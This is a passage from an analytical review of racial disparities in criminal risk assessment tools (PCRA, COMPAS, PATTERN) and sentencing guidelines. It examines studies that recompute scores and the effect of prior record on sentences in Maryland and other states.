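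The correlations from the PCRA study imply that adding race to a simple linear model would lower the weight on criminal history by only about 1%, because race adds so little to a prediction that already uses criminal history. In the matched sample, criminal history hardly acts as a statistical stand-in for race when it predicts violent arrest. This is a better argument against that reading of Harcourt than calling criminal history a "mediator".

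This does not refute Harcourt's main argument. Black people in the PCRA study did have longer records on average, and the 76% figure implies that a score that relies on criminal history will reproduce most of the association between race and violent arrest. Skeem and Lowenkamp come close to conceding this. They call their concerns about criminal history "loosely consistent" with Harcourt's, and expect heavy reliance on it to add more to disparities in imprisonment than reliance on predictors less strongly associated with race. They mostly object to his calling criminal history a "proxy" for race.

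The word "mediator" also suggests a causal chain from race to criminal history to a later arrest. Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledge that associations can't establish such a chain. If police patrol a neighbourhood heavily for years, the patrols could produce both a resident's earlier and later arrests. His record would then look like a mediator even if it didn't cause the later arrests.

A newer test compares how well a model predicts race with how well it predicts the outcome its designers wanted. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, borrows the idea from psychology, where a depression questionnaire should not measure anxiety better than it measures depression. An analyst takes a finished model, recalibrates its predictions separately for each outcome, and compares the average errors. The model passes only if its errors in predicting race are clearly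 larger than its errors in predicting every acceptable outcome. In an admissions example, Coston could show this for gender but not for race. A model that doesn't pass may still be valid, because the test can miss a real difference.

In a rough comparison, the PCRA seems to separate people by later arrest better than by race, though not by a wide margin. In the matched sample, a person with a new arrest outscored a person without one 73% of the time. In the unmatched sample, a randomly chosen Black person would outscore a randomly chosen White person about 65% of the time if scores follow bell curves.

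Passing Coston's test would not answer Harcourt's objection, because a score can predict arrest much better than it predicts race and still be higher on average for one group. The test also assumes that the outcome being predicted is an acceptable one. Coston recommends using several measures of what the designers want to predict, which helps if the measures have different flaws. Rearrest and reconviction share a flaw, since both depend on police catching someone.

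### "Bias predicting bias"

Critics can accept all the results of the PCRA study and still object that biased arrest records are predicting biased arrests. Skeem and Lowenkamp reject this objection for three reasons. First, criminal history predicts violent arrest about equally well for Black and White people. Second, the PCRA's other domains improve the prediction even after the model accounts for criminal history. Third, instruments like the PCRA have predicted offending reported by the people themselves or by others who knew them.

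The first reason is weak, because biased policing can produce the same pattern. Suppose a White man commits ten offences a year and police catch one in ten, while a Black man commits five and police catch one in five. Each gets about one arrest a year, so they build up similar records and have similar chances of a new arrest. If others in their groups resemble them, the regression test will show no bias. The score will still rate the two men as equally risky, even though the Black man offends half as often.

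The second reason shows that the PCRA does more than match old arrests with new ones. But unemployment could predict arrest partly because people without jobs spend more time in public, where police can see them. We therefore can't tell from an item's extra predictive power whether it predicts criminal conduct or detection by police.

The third argument is the strongest of the three because its evidence doesn't come from the police. But that evidence concerns other instruments, and one of the two works cited is a study of mental disorder and violence. It shows only that such instruments predict offending to some degree. To settle whether scores mean the same for both races, researchers would have to compare self-reported offending among Black and White people with the same score, and even then the groups might differ in how candidly they answer.

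Skeem and Lowenkamp's most persuasive defence is that they mainly use arrests for violence as the outcome, although the score itself still counts drug arrests. Their conclusion that the findings are not "mere artifacts" of selection by police is reasonable for violence, but selection may still affect the scores. The objection also still largely applies when the outcome is arrest for any offence, which was the outcome used to set the points for each item.

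### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about validation by race concerns COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were more likely than White defendants to have a medium or high score. Several researchers, including Lowenkamp, replied that COMPAS was fair because people in the same risk category had similar rates of rearrest regardless of race.

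The two sides had measured different things, and Chouldechova's identity implies that an imperfect tool can't equalise both across groups when one group is rearrested at a higher rate. The dispute left many people thinking that COMPAS at least met the standard its defenders had chosen.

Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, found that whether scores mean the same for Black and White defendants depends on how long researchers follow them. They used ProPublica's data on roughly 10,000 defendants, but measured how long each person went without a new arrest instead of whether one occurred within two years. Within each risk category, they compared the shares of Black and White defendants who had not been rearrested as time passed. To judge whether a gap was larger than chance would produce, they compared it with the gaps that appeared when they shuffled the race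 labels many times, and they adjusted for having checked many dates.

In the first months, there was no detectable racial difference within any risk category. A difference became detectable in the low-risk category after about nine months. It persisted among people with the same score from 1 to 10, and when the scores were altered in the direction that worked against the finding. A study might therefore report that COMPAS treats the groups alike if it follows people for six months, but report the opposite if it follows them for two years.

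The evidence became strong enough to show a difference at nine months, but the groups may have begun to diverge earlier. Few low-risk people are rearrested in any given month, so a steady difference would take a while to show up.

Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, work and social support may explain the difference, which would fit a pattern of more arrests among Black defendants. They assume that race has no direct effect on the time to a new arrest among people with the same circumstances and risk category. This lets them conclude that something outside the score affects rearrest, but their test can't identify what. Because they measure rearrest, heavier policing of low-risk Black defendants could produce the same curves as worse housing.

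### PATTERN and early release from federal prison

Harcourt objected to using risk scores to choose prisoners for early release, and since 2020 the federal government has done something close to that. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners with eligible offences earn up to 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. The risk scores come from PATTERN, which has four scoresheets, one for general recidivism and one for violence for each sex. Prisoners in the minimum or low category on both of their scoresheets can earn another five days per 30. On the men's general scoresheet, the criminal history score can add 40 points, more than any other item.

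The Act requires a yearly check for racial neutrality. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year ending September 2019. It defines general recidivism as a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years of release.

| General scoresheet | Black men | White men | Black women | White women |
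|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score at last assessment | 42.8 | 29.8 | 20.5 | 20.3 |
| In the medium or high category | 59% | 38% | 21% | 20% |
| General recidivism within three years | 50% | 43% | 27% | 34% |

The gap between Black and White men's average scores is about 0.6 standard deviations, close to the unmatched figure for the PCRA. About 62% of White men and 41% of Black men scored low enough on this scoresheet for the extra credit. That 21-percentage-point difference is three times the difference in recidivism. Even an unbiased score can widen a gap this way, because many people in each category do not behave as predicted.

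PATTERN, however, overstated Black men's risk relative to White men's. At the same general score, a Black man's chance of recidivism was 6.6 percentage points lower than a White man's. Among men with no recidivism, 41% of Black men and 19% of White men were in the medium or high category. Chouldechova's trade-off can't fully explain this gap, because those categories were also correct less often for Black men (66%) than for White men (72%).

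The women's results show why average scores are a poor test of fairness. Black and White women had almost identical average scores, and nearly the same share of each group was in the upper risk categories. But Black women had less recidivism, and their chance of it was 7.9 percentage points lower than that of White women with the same score. The scores therefore overstated Black women's risk relative to White women's.

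The men's violence scoresheet is biased in the other direction: at the same score, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than White men to have a new arrest for violence. The PCRA study found a difference in the same direction, but PATTERN, unlike that study, counts weapons offences as violence. Police find many illegal weapons by stopping and searching people, so part of the 4.9-point difference may reflect whom they search.

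The results for general recidivism differ between the two federal tools. In the unmatched PCRA sample, Black people had more arrests than White people with the same score, while on PATTERN, Black men had less recidivism than White men with the same score. The tools use different items and cover different people, and PATTERN counts returns to custody as recidivism. Finding no racial difference for one tool is therefore weak evidence that another has none, even in the same justice system.

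PATTERN's bias also varies among groups other than Black and White people. At the same general score, recidivism was 4.3 points lower for Hispanic men than for White men, 9.3 points lower for Asian men and 12.5 points higher for Native American men. Correcting the scores for one group could easily leave the bias for the others unchanged.

The National Institute of Justice calls these differences its leading concern about the tool. It reports that PATTERN overstated Black men's and women's risk by more than in earlier checks. Changes in arrest rates may have contributed, but the problem for Black women already appeared in the data used to develop the tool. The Justice Department had earlier moved the cut-offs between categories, which reduced the racial impact without changing what a given score meant.

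The Bureau of Prisons is trying to collect data on reconvictions, which could replace rearrests as the outcome. This would exclude arrests that prosecutors or courts rejected, but it would still miss offences that never led to an arrest, and the outcome would also depend on prosecutors' decisions. If police arrest Black men more readily for the same conduct, the tool exaggerates their offending by more than the 6.6 points measured against arrests.

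Everyone in the 2019 group left prison before PATTERN came into use, so researchers calculated their scores afterwards from old files. The results therefore indicate who would have qualified for extra credit, but not how staff used the scores or who went home sooner. The next yearly check was due to cover the first people to leave prison with PATTERN scores, but it had not appeared on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page by January 2026.

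## Recomputed models: what changes when inputs are removed, added or adjusted

Validation studies test an instrument as it stands, which makes it hard to tell how any single input affects its results. Researchers can find out by recomputing the same people's scores with an input removed, added or adjusted. The people and their later arrests stay the same, so any change in accuracy or the racial gap comes from the change to the score.

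The main studies of this kind use data on recently arrested people, most of them awaiting trial, rather than people about to be sentenced. Dismissals and acquittals remove many defendants before sentencing, so the same input might matter more or less among those who remain.

### Where defendants live

The owner of COMPAS keeps the formula secret, but the COMPAS questionnaire asks about crime, gangs and drugs in the defendant's neighbourhood. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, estimated how much neighbourhood contributes to the scores, using Broward County data from 2013 to 2016. The study matched the home addresses of 4,775 male defendants to census figures on the racial make-up, poverty, education and employment of the surrounding area.

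Jabri fitted a model on half of the men to predict their COMPAS scores from age, prior record, current charge and neighbourhood, then subtracted neighbourhood's estimated contribution from the scores of the other half. Jabri rated about as many of these other men high risk as COMPAS had (counting its medium and high categories together), and checked both sets of ratings against rearrests within two years.

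| | COMPAS | Neighbourhood removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all men | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Correct predictions, Black men | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Correct predictions, White men | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| False positive rate, Black men | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| False positive rate, White men | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| False negative rate, Black men | 28.1% | 29.9% |
| False negative rate, White men | 54.2% | 49.0% |

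Removing neighbourhood lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and narrowed the racial gap in false positives from 28.8 points to 20.4. But 5.2 of those 8.4 points came from wrongly rating more White men high risk, and only 3.2 from wrongly rating fewer Black men high risk. This is partly because the method fixes the number of high ratings, so someone else has to take the place of each Black man who moves down. A court that dropped neighbourhood and gave fewer high ratings could narrow the gap without rating more White men high risk.

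Neighbourhood also accounted for 19% to 24% of the 0.69 standard deviation gap between Black and White men's average scores, but only about 3% to 7% of the variation in scores that the models explained. In one version, moving from a low-scoring neighbourhood (the 25th percentile) to a high-scoring one (the 75th) raised a man's score as much as nearly four more prior offences would.

These estimates may exaggerate the effect of neighbourhood itself. Jabri had to assume that the COMPAS answers missing from the data were unrelated to neighbourhood, but COMPAS also asks about work, schooling and friends. If men in poor areas are more often unemployed, some of the effect of unemployment will look like an effect of neighbourhood.

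The finding about accuracy does not depend on that assumption, because Jabri also predicted rearrest directly, without using COMPAS scores. Adding neighbourhood to a model with age, prior record and charge barely improved its predictions for men whose data had not been used to fit it. The model's score on a measure of fit, where 0 means no predictive power, rose from 0.094 to 0.097 in one test and stayed at 0.095 in another.

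Even this tiny improvement might disappear if researchers could measure offending instead of arrests. Jabri assumes that the same offence is equally likely to lead to arrest whatever the offender's race. If police instead catch a larger share of offenders in some neighbourhoods, adding neighbourhood can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse, as the opposite-signs theorem shows.

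In the simulation by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues from the section on formal models, a 30-year-old with two prior arrests has a 43% chance of offending again if police arrested him outside a heavily policed district. If police arrested him inside one, his chance might be 21% or 67%, for example, depending on what the simulation assumes about unrecorded offending. At 21%, leaving location out of the score would improve predictions of offending.

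They also tried a medical example in which the true outcome is known, whereas courts have no comparable record of who offended. Hospitals often choose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, although the aim is to find those with the greatest medical need. A model that used only current health found more high-need patients than one that also used past spending and demographic details. It also selected more Black patients, however many places were available. The data were a synthetic version of real patient records, made to protect privacy, and included both later illness and later spending.

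### Dropping or down-weighting prior record

When Jabri removed the number of prior offences from the model of rearrest, the measure of fit fell by about 40%, from 0.097 to 0.054 in one test and from 0.095 to 0.059 in the other. Black men had 2.1 more prior offences than White men on average, and each offence added 0.094 standard deviations to the COMPAS score. The difference in prior offences therefore accounts for 0.20 standard deviations, or 29% of the racial gap in scores. Neighbourhood contributes a similar amount to the gap, but only prior offences substantially improve the prediction of rearrest.

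COMPAS seems to depend on youth at least as much as on a long record, contrary to Harcourt's claim that risk has collapsed into prior record. In Jabri's model, age accounted for 45% of the explained variation in COMPAS scores, and the number of prior offences accounted for 30%. Relying on age may not reduce the racial gap, since the Black men in the sample were five years younger on average than the White men.

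The benefit of dropping prior record depends on which inputs remain. When Jabri left prior record out of the model of COMPAS scores, the weight on the Black share of a neighbourhood's population rose from 0.12 to 0.30, because neighbourhood then served as a rough guide to who had a long record. A designer who removed prior record but kept address could therefore bring back part of the disparity in a less defensible form. Removing neighbourhood instead had a similar but smaller effect, raising the weight on each prior offence by 5% to 8%.

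Designers could also keep prior record but give it less weight. Jabri tested only its complete removal, but the algebra of a linear model shows roughly what to expect. If designers refit the other weights each time, the racial gap in average scores changes in proportion to the cut in prior record's weight. The increase in average squared error is proportional to the square of the cut. The first cuts therefore add the least error, because the original weight was the one that minimised it. Suppose dropping prior record altogether would reduce the gap by 20% and raise the error by 4%. Halving its weight would then reduce the gap by 10% but raise the error by only 1%.

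That makes down-weighting more attractive than the results for complete removal suggest. It also fits Zilka and colleagues' recommendation to give drug arrests less weight. But the calculation measures error against arrests, so it may overstate the loss of accuracy if arrests reflect policing more than conduct.

The opposite reform is to remove everything except prior record. According to Yang and Dobbie, the U.S. Parole Commission eventually dropped employment, education, residence and family from the Salient Factor Score because it considered them "heavily correlated with race". If so, part of the narrowing that Harcourt describes was an attempt to be racially fair. But the Commission kept prior convictions and imprisonment, which are also correlated with race.

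A tool that uses only prior record can produce a larger racial gap than a broader one because other factors may dilute the gap. Suppose Black defendants score 0.5 standard deviations higher than White defendants on prior record, but only 0.1 higher on a second factor that predicts rearrest equally well. The two factors are unrelated within each group, and the tool gives them equal weight. The gaps add up to 0.6, but the standard deviation also rises, to √2, or about 1.41. The gap in the combined score is therefore 0.6 ÷ 1.41, or about 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for prior record alone.

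Adding factors doesn't always reduce disparity. If the groups also differed by 0.5 on the second factor, the combined gap would be 0.71. In this example, the second factor reduces disparity only if the groups differ on it by less than about 0.21. That may explain why the federal PCRA had the same racial gap as its criminal history domain. Some of its other inputs, such as substance abuse, narrowed the gap, while employment and education widened it. A commission that wants a tool with less racial disparity should look for predictors on which the groups are similar, because adding predictors without regard to this may not help.

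### Using race to remove race

Removing every input correlated with race would solve the problem, but it would also eliminate most scores. Yang and Dobbie found that Black and White defendants in New York City differed on nearly every input the researchers examined. Yang and Dobbie propose two procedures that keep the inputs but prevent them from acting as proxies for race. Both procedures use race when fitting the model, but neither gives different scores to two people who differ only in race.

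They call the first procedure "colorblinding inputs", and it adapts a method that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor published in 2011. It has two steps:

1. Fit the model with race included, so that the weight on prior record reflects only differences among people of the same race.
2. Predict each person's risk with those weights, but enter the same value for race for everyone, namely the average in the data.

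In Yang and Dobbie's invented example, introduced earlier, the first step gives

chance of missing court = 3.8% + 54.1 × record + 33.0 × race

where "record" and "race" are each 0 or 1, and the last two numbers are percentage points. Half the defendants are Black, so the second step enters 0.5 for race. Everyone without a record gets a predicted risk of 20%, and everyone with one gets 74%. An ordinary race-blind model would give them 11% and 82%. The procedure removes both the direct effect of race, because nobody's own race enters the prediction, and the proxy effect, because the weight on prior record no longer makes up for race's absence.

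The second procedure, "minorities as Whites", fits the model using only White defendants and applies the resulting weights to everyone. Yang and Dobbie suggest it for cases where policing may have distorted the link between prior record and later conduct for Black defendants but not for White ones. In their example, prior record gets a weight of 66.6 points, close to the race-blind weight of 70.7. Since 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the White defendants have a record, the gap in average predicted risk is 33 points, compared with 27 under the first procedure and 35 under the race-blind model.

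Which procedure leaves the smaller gap depends on the data. The order reverses in the earlier model with occasional and frequent offenders, where the two groups offended equally but police caught one group's offences twice as often. A race-blind score would put that group's average risk 2.5 points higher. The first procedure would reduce the gap to 1.8 points, and fitting the model only to the lightly policed group would reduce it to 1.2. Neither removes the gap, because both still count the extra arrests on the heavily policed group's records.

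Yang and Dobbie acknowledge this limit. They know of no government that tries to correct for inaccurate records, for instance by giving a prior conviction a different meaning for Black and White defendants. They recommend finding inputs without this problem.

They say they know of nobody who uses either procedure, but they quote an interim report in which Pennsylvania's sentencing commission described something very similar to the first. The commission found that race and county predicted reoffending. It left both off the scoresheet but controlled for them when estimating the effects of other factors.

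### The correction in New York City

To test the procedures, Yang and Dobbie used 264,379 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which New York City courts released Black or White men before trial. The outcome was whether a defendant missed a court date, which 16% of the Black defendants and 10% of the White defendants did. New York law allowed judges to consider only this risk when setting bail. The results therefore concern an earlier stage of the case than sentencing and a different kind of risk from the one that matters there.

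The table shows how much some inputs changed the predicted chance of missing court, in percentage points. The first procedure uses the weights in the first column, and the second uses those in the last.

| Input | Race included | Race left out | White defendants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years older | −2.6 | −2.8 | −1.2 |
| One more missed court date in the past | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| One more misdemeanour conviction | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
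| One more felony conviction | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Charged with drink-driving | −6.4 | −7.2 | −4.2 |
| Charged with a property offence | −1.3 | −1.5 | +2.6 |

Leaving out race changed the weights on prior record only slightly. The largest change was for drink-driving charges, which were three times as common among White defendants. Without race as an input, the model gives people with those charges slightly lower risk scores because they are more likely to be White.

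Yang and Dobbie also simulated release decisions at every possible release rate. The first procedure always increased the Black share of people released compared with a race-blind model, especially when courts released few defendants. They report that both procedures substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained.

The corrections had a small effect on average scores. When each model's full set of weights is applied to the average Black defendant and the average White defendant, their predicted risks differ by about 2.4 percentage points under the race-blind model and 2.1 under each corrected model, a reduction of roughly an eighth. In a city with so many cases, a change of that size can still affect many people, particularly those near a cut-off.

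Most of the remaining gap comes from missed court dates, which are one part of prior record. Black defendants had missed one more on average, which by itself would produce a gap of 2.5 points. The other inputs roughly cancel each other out. Prior record in New York therefore mainly carried disparity into the scores and only slightly served as a statistical stand-in for race. The PCRA data showed a similar pattern, since adding race would have lowered the weight on criminal history by only about 1%.

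Other inputs could stand in for race more strongly when a model predicts rearrest than when it predicts missed court dates. In the New York data, 30% of Black defendants and 19% of White defendants were rearrested before their cases ended, a wider gap than for missed court dates. If the gap were still wider after the model accounted for the other inputs, leaving out race would distort those inputs' weights more.

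The first procedure would probably reduce accuracy very little in New York. Including race raised the share of variation in missed court dates that the model explained only slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. These low percentages also mean that all of these models predicted individual behaviour poorly.

### Amplified disparity and the cost of equal ratings

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that standard prediction models make racial bias worse. Using ProPublica's COMPAS data from Broward County, they labeled scores of 6 to 10 high risk and lower scores low risk. They then fitted a logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict each person's label.

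Their measure of bias compares how often each group is rated high risk. The rate for people who were not Black was 48.21% of the rate for Black people in the original data, and 37.55% in the model's predictions. They say the model amplified bias by the difference, 10.66 percentage points. This means Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions.

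This measure counts any difference between the groups' rates as bias, even if it reflects a difference in offending, so it corresponds to disparate impact, not predictive bias. The model was also predicting COMPAS scores, not rearrests. The result therefore shows that an imitation of COMPAS was more unequal than COMPAS, but not that COMPAS exaggerates the disparity in arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further and suggest that COMPAS probably amplifies the bias in its own training data by at least as much.

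They explain the amplification by saying that a model built for accuracy picks up traits correlated with being Black. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no ratings could produce the same effect. Suppose 60% of people with long records and 30% of people with short records have a high-risk label. Half of the Black people and a quarter of the White people have long records, so 45% of Black people and 37.5% of White people have the label. A model that predicts the likelier label for each person will rate everyone with a long record high risk and everyone else low risk, so it will rate 50% of Black people and 25% of White people high risk. The model's probabilities match the data for both groups, and the extra disparity comes only from the cut-off. Sentencing instruments that sort people into categories can create disparity the same way, so this effect matters for courts whether or not the claim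 about COMPAS is right.

The study also compared each Black defendant with otherwise similar people, using three methods meant to isolate the effect of race. Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher. COMPAS doesn't use race as an input, so the remaining difference has to come from answers that the data didn't include or that the comparison didn't fully account for. Jabri's results suggest that neighbourhood, or something closely tied to it, could be one of them.

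To measure how much accuracy is lost by making the model fairer, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai adjusted it until it rated nearly equal shares of each group high risk. Accuracy in predicting the COMPAS label fell by 31% for Black people and 5% for everyone else. The researchers then checked the ratings against follow-up data on rearrest.

| Type of error | Standard model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
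| Black people rated high risk but not rearrested | 63 | 2 |
| Other people rated high risk but not rearrested | 27 | 1 |
| Black people rated low risk but rearrested | 107 | 250 |
| Other people rated low risk but rearrested | 124 | 171 |

The adjusted model wrongly rated 87 fewer people high risk, but it missed 190 more people who were later rearrested. It seems to have equalised the ratings largely by giving very few people a high one. Much of the loss in accuracy could come from that drop in high ratings, so the model is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by equalising ratings. Jabri avoided this problem by keeping the number of high ratings about the same, and found a much smaller loss from partly reducing the disparity.

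Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the lost accuracy matters little because rearrest is a biased measure of crime. They also cite work by Emily Black and colleagues showing that there are almost always several equally accurate models, some with less disparate impact than others. Jabri's results support this point well. The strength of the argument about rearrest depends on the offence. If the 190 missed rearrests were mostly for drug possession, policing may explain many of them. Evidence from crime surveys and police reports makes that much less likely for robbery and assault, and the study does not separate the missed rearrests by offence.

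### Why recomputed scores can't predict sentences

All of these studies change the score and hold everything else fixed. To estimate how many people would be detained under a new score, Yang and Dobbie assume that courts release everyone below a chosen level of risk and detain everyone above it. Judges can ignore a score or follow it only for some defendants. They may also respond to a change in its inputs. If a commission halves the weight on prior record, a judge who still has the full record can compensate by giving it more weight. A judge who learns that a score leaves out neighbourhood can look at the defendant's address.

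Judges usually see less of the score than researchers do. In Broward County, they see a number from 1 to 10 and a category, but not the raw score that Jabri analysed. A correction that lowers a defendant's raw score can therefore leave what the judge sees unchanged, but if the score is near a boundary, even a tiny correction can move the defendant from medium to low.

The recorded outcomes also depend partly on what judges did with the old scores. Jabri cites research by Bo Cowgill on Broward County, which found that scoring just high enough to reach a higher COMPAS category affected how long people stayed in jail before trial and slightly increased reoffending. A new score that changed who was detained could therefore change who was rearrested. Jabri tried to account for time in jail in a separate analysis, but acknowledges that scores might affect rearrest in other ways. The New York study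 has a related gap because it includes only the roughly 85% of defendants who were released. Nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed court. The weights might be different for the people judges detained, and a new score would most need to assess those people correctly if courts released more of them.

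## Sentencing data: how much prior record adds to racial gaps in punishment

Unlike recomputed scores, guideline systems provide data on the sentences judges imposed when prior record officially counted. But these data are weaker evidence about risk scores, because most sentencing commissions did not fit their points for prior record to data on rearrests.

### One robbery, two records

The Sentencing Project's *Appendices* (2026) includes Maryland's grid for crimes against persons. Suppose two 30-year-old men each rob a shop with a gun and injure nobody. Each robbery scores 7 points, 5 for its seriousness and 2 for the gun, under the rules in the Maryland State Commission on Criminal Sentencing Policy's *An Assessment of Racial Differences in Maryland Guidelines-Eligible Sentencing Events* (2023).

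The first man has no record, so his offender score (Maryland's name for the criminal history score) is 0. The second man's earlier convictions count as a "moderate" record, worth 3 points. He gets another point because he was on probation at the time of the robbery and one more because he had violated probation before, which brings his score to 5.

The grid recommends 3 to 8 years for the first man and 9 to 14 years for the second. The second man's record more than doubles the midpoint, from 5.5 to 11.5 years. If his record had been "major", his score would have been 7 and the range 12 to 20 years. One old conviction can also count several times, through the conviction itself, the probation that followed and a violation of that probation.

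Prior record multiplies short sentences the most but adds more years to long ones. For a minor offence with a score of 2, the midpoint rises from 3 months with no record to 5.5 years with the longest, which is 22 times as long and adds just over 5 years. For an offence score of 9, it rises from 7.5 years to 25, which is 3.3 times as long but adds 17.5 years.

### Multipliers on paper and in practice

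The Robina Institute calculated this kind of multiplier for the main sentencing grids of twelve jurisdictions, dividing the recommended prison term in the top criminal history category by the term in the bottom one. The average across offence levels ranged from 1.7 in the District of Columbia to 14.4 in Kansas. In the two states where the institute also used actual sentences, the multipliers were more than twice as high as those based on recommended terms: 10.1 instead of 4.7 in Minnesota, and 21.0 instead of 9.8 in Washington.

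Ghandnoosh, Boxerman and Barry (2026), in *Re-Punished for the Past*, measured the effect of prior record on long sentences in four states, using data from four years between 2012 and 2022. They work or worked for The Sentencing Project, which campaigns for less imprisonment. The multipliers below cover offences that can carry a sentence of ten years or more, and the last column covers people with a record who received a sentence that long.

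| State | Multiplier on paper | Multiplier in practice | Share of long sentences attributed to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 3.9 | 4.8 | 63% |
| Minnesota | 1.8 | 1.6 | 30% |
| Pennsylvania | 2.2 | 2.0 | 45% |
| Washington | 3.0 | 1.9 | 41% |

The first multiplier compares the longest record with no record, while the second compares the typical person who has any record with the average person who has none. A typical record in Maryland therefore had a larger effect in practice than the longest possible record has on paper.

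The last column probably exaggerates the effect of prior record within each offence level. It compares people who received at least ten years with everyone who had no record and a similarly serious offence, including those who got less than ten years. Suppose half the people convicted of an offence get 6 years and half get 12, regardless of record. The average for people without a record is 9 years, so the method would attribute 3 years of every 12-year sentence, or 25%, to a record that had no effect. The multipliers in practice avoid this error because they include people with records whatever sentence they received.

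Among people with sentences of ten years or more, Black people's criminal history scores were 30% higher than White people's in Maryland, 28% higher in Minnesota and 46% higher in Pennsylvania. The two groups' offences were about equally serious, but Black people's sentences were longer. The gap ranged from two years and seven months in Minnesota to five and a half years in Pennsylvania, with Maryland in between. Ghandnoosh and colleagues think Black people's higher criminal history scores contributed to their longer sentences.

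In Washington, Black people had slightly lower criminal history scores and slightly less serious offences than White people, yet their sentences were three years and five months longer on average. Something other than the score must explain that gap, and it could be operating in the other states too, so their results should be read with caution. The averages are also sensitive to life sentences, which the researchers count as 100 years. If life sentences became one percentage point more common in one group, its average would rise by about ten months.

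### How much disparity exists before sentencing

Racial gaps in criminal history scores are modest. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite a range of 0.19 to 0.29 standard deviations, which would mean the average Black defendant scores higher than roughly 58% to 61% of White defendants. But a modest gap can have a large effect if one more point moves someone from probation to prison.

The Robina Institute examined this effect in four states using data from 2012. Black defendants' criminal history scores were on average 21% to 30% higher than White defendants', and their offences were 6% to 16% more serious. The institute then counted how many more Black defendants were recommended for prison than would have been if Black and White defendants had been spread across the sentencing grid in the same proportions. It divided this excess into people whose offence called for prison whatever their record, people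 with less serious offences whose record brought them into the prison range, and people subject to a special rule such as a mandatory minimum.

In the table, the first three columns of figures give the Black rate per head of population as a multiple of the White rate.

| State | Felony conviction | Recommended prison | Imposed prison | Share of excess due to long records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 57% |
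| Minnesota | 7.4 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 56% |
| North Carolina | 3.4 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 41% |
| Washington | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 49% |

The last column covers only the disparity that arises between conviction and the recommended sentence, so it does not show that prior record causes about half of the racial disparity in prison. Removing the excess due to long records would lower Minnesota's ratio for recommended prison from 10.8 to about 8.9, and Washington's from 4.5 to about 4.1. These figures are rough because the shares come from each state's main grid, while the ratios cover all felonies. Even so, most of the disparity already existed at conviction.

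The calculation also considers only who goes to prison. It leaves out the effect of prior record on sentence length and any influence a record may have had on whether prosecutors charged a felony. In Minnesota, judges imposed an average of 16.7 months in prison on Black defendants and 9.9 months on White defendants, with those who avoided prison counted as zero. The institute attributes almost half of that difference to criminal history and other factors that vary among people whose offences are equally serious.

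### Maryland's offender scores

The Maryland State Commission on Criminal Sentencing Policy examined 27,148 sentencings from 2018 to 2020. Black people accounted for 63% of them, compared with 29% of the state's population. The average offender score, on a scale from 0 to 9, was 2.8 for Black defendants, 2.2 for White defendants and 1.1 for Hispanic defendants.

| Part of the offender score | Points | Black | White |
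|---|---|---|---|
| Under supervision at the time of the offence | 1 | 27.1% | 22.5% |
| Juvenile record (counted only under age 23) | 1 or 2 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Any adult record | 1, 3 or 5 | 69.8% | 63.5% |
| Major adult record | 5 | 24.8% | 16.9% |
| Earlier probation or parole violation | 1 | 28.1% | 24.8% |

Major records account for about 0.4 of the 0.6-point gap between Black and White defendants, because they add 5 points each and are 7.9 percentage points more common among Black defendants. Supervision and past violations together account for less than 0.1 points of the gap.

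A defendant can get a major record from one very serious conviction or from ten or more of the least serious kind. To find out whether Black defendants were getting major records by accumulating minor convictions, the commission checked the records of 54,407 people sentenced between 2008 and 2012. Only 72 people of any race had gotten a major record that way. But 32% of Black defendants had an earlier conviction in one of the three most serious categories, compared with 13% of White defendants.

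This is evidence against the idea that police built up these scores through a series of petty arrests. It doesn't rule out an effect of drug policing, because the third most serious category includes making or selling narcotics. A man with one conviction for selling heroin has a serious record by this measure, and the earlier evidence from Seattle suggests that his chance of getting that record depended partly on where he sold it.

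Maryland judges departed from the recommendations by similar proportions for Black and White defendants. The median sentence was 34% of the guideline midpoint for Black defendants and 31% for White defendants. The recommendations differed much more, with an average midpoint of 5.7 years for Black defendants and 3.6 years for White defendants.

The commission did not calculate how much of that 2.1-year difference came from offender scores and how much from the seriousness of the offences, but the person-offence grid allows a rough guess. Raising the offender score from 2 to 3 adds 6 months to the midpoint for an offence score of 4, and 18 months for an offence score of 7. So an average difference of 0.6 points in offender score would probably explain less than half of the gap.

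However, the data count some of the effect of prior record on sentences as an effect of the current offence's seriousness. One of the two most common firearms felonies among Black defendants was possessing a gun after a conviction for a violent crime or certain drug crimes. This offence requires the earlier conviction, and it usually carries a mandatory minimum of five years. Black people accounted for 92% of those sentenced for firearms felonies with mandatory minimums.

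Hispanic defendants had low offender scores but received a median sentence of 48% of the midpoint, well above the other groups. The commission suggests that judges may have been responding to serious offences by people with little or no record. The figure is uncertain because ethnicity was missing in 18% of cases, but it shows that a group with short records can still receive relatively severe sentences.

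### Comparing people with the same record

The Maryland State Commission on Criminal Sentencing Policy concluded that the guidelines largely achieve their purpose, because racial differences shrank after it accounted for offences and records. How reassuring this is depends on whether the comparison is meant to measure differences between people with similar offences and records or the whole racial gap in sentencing.

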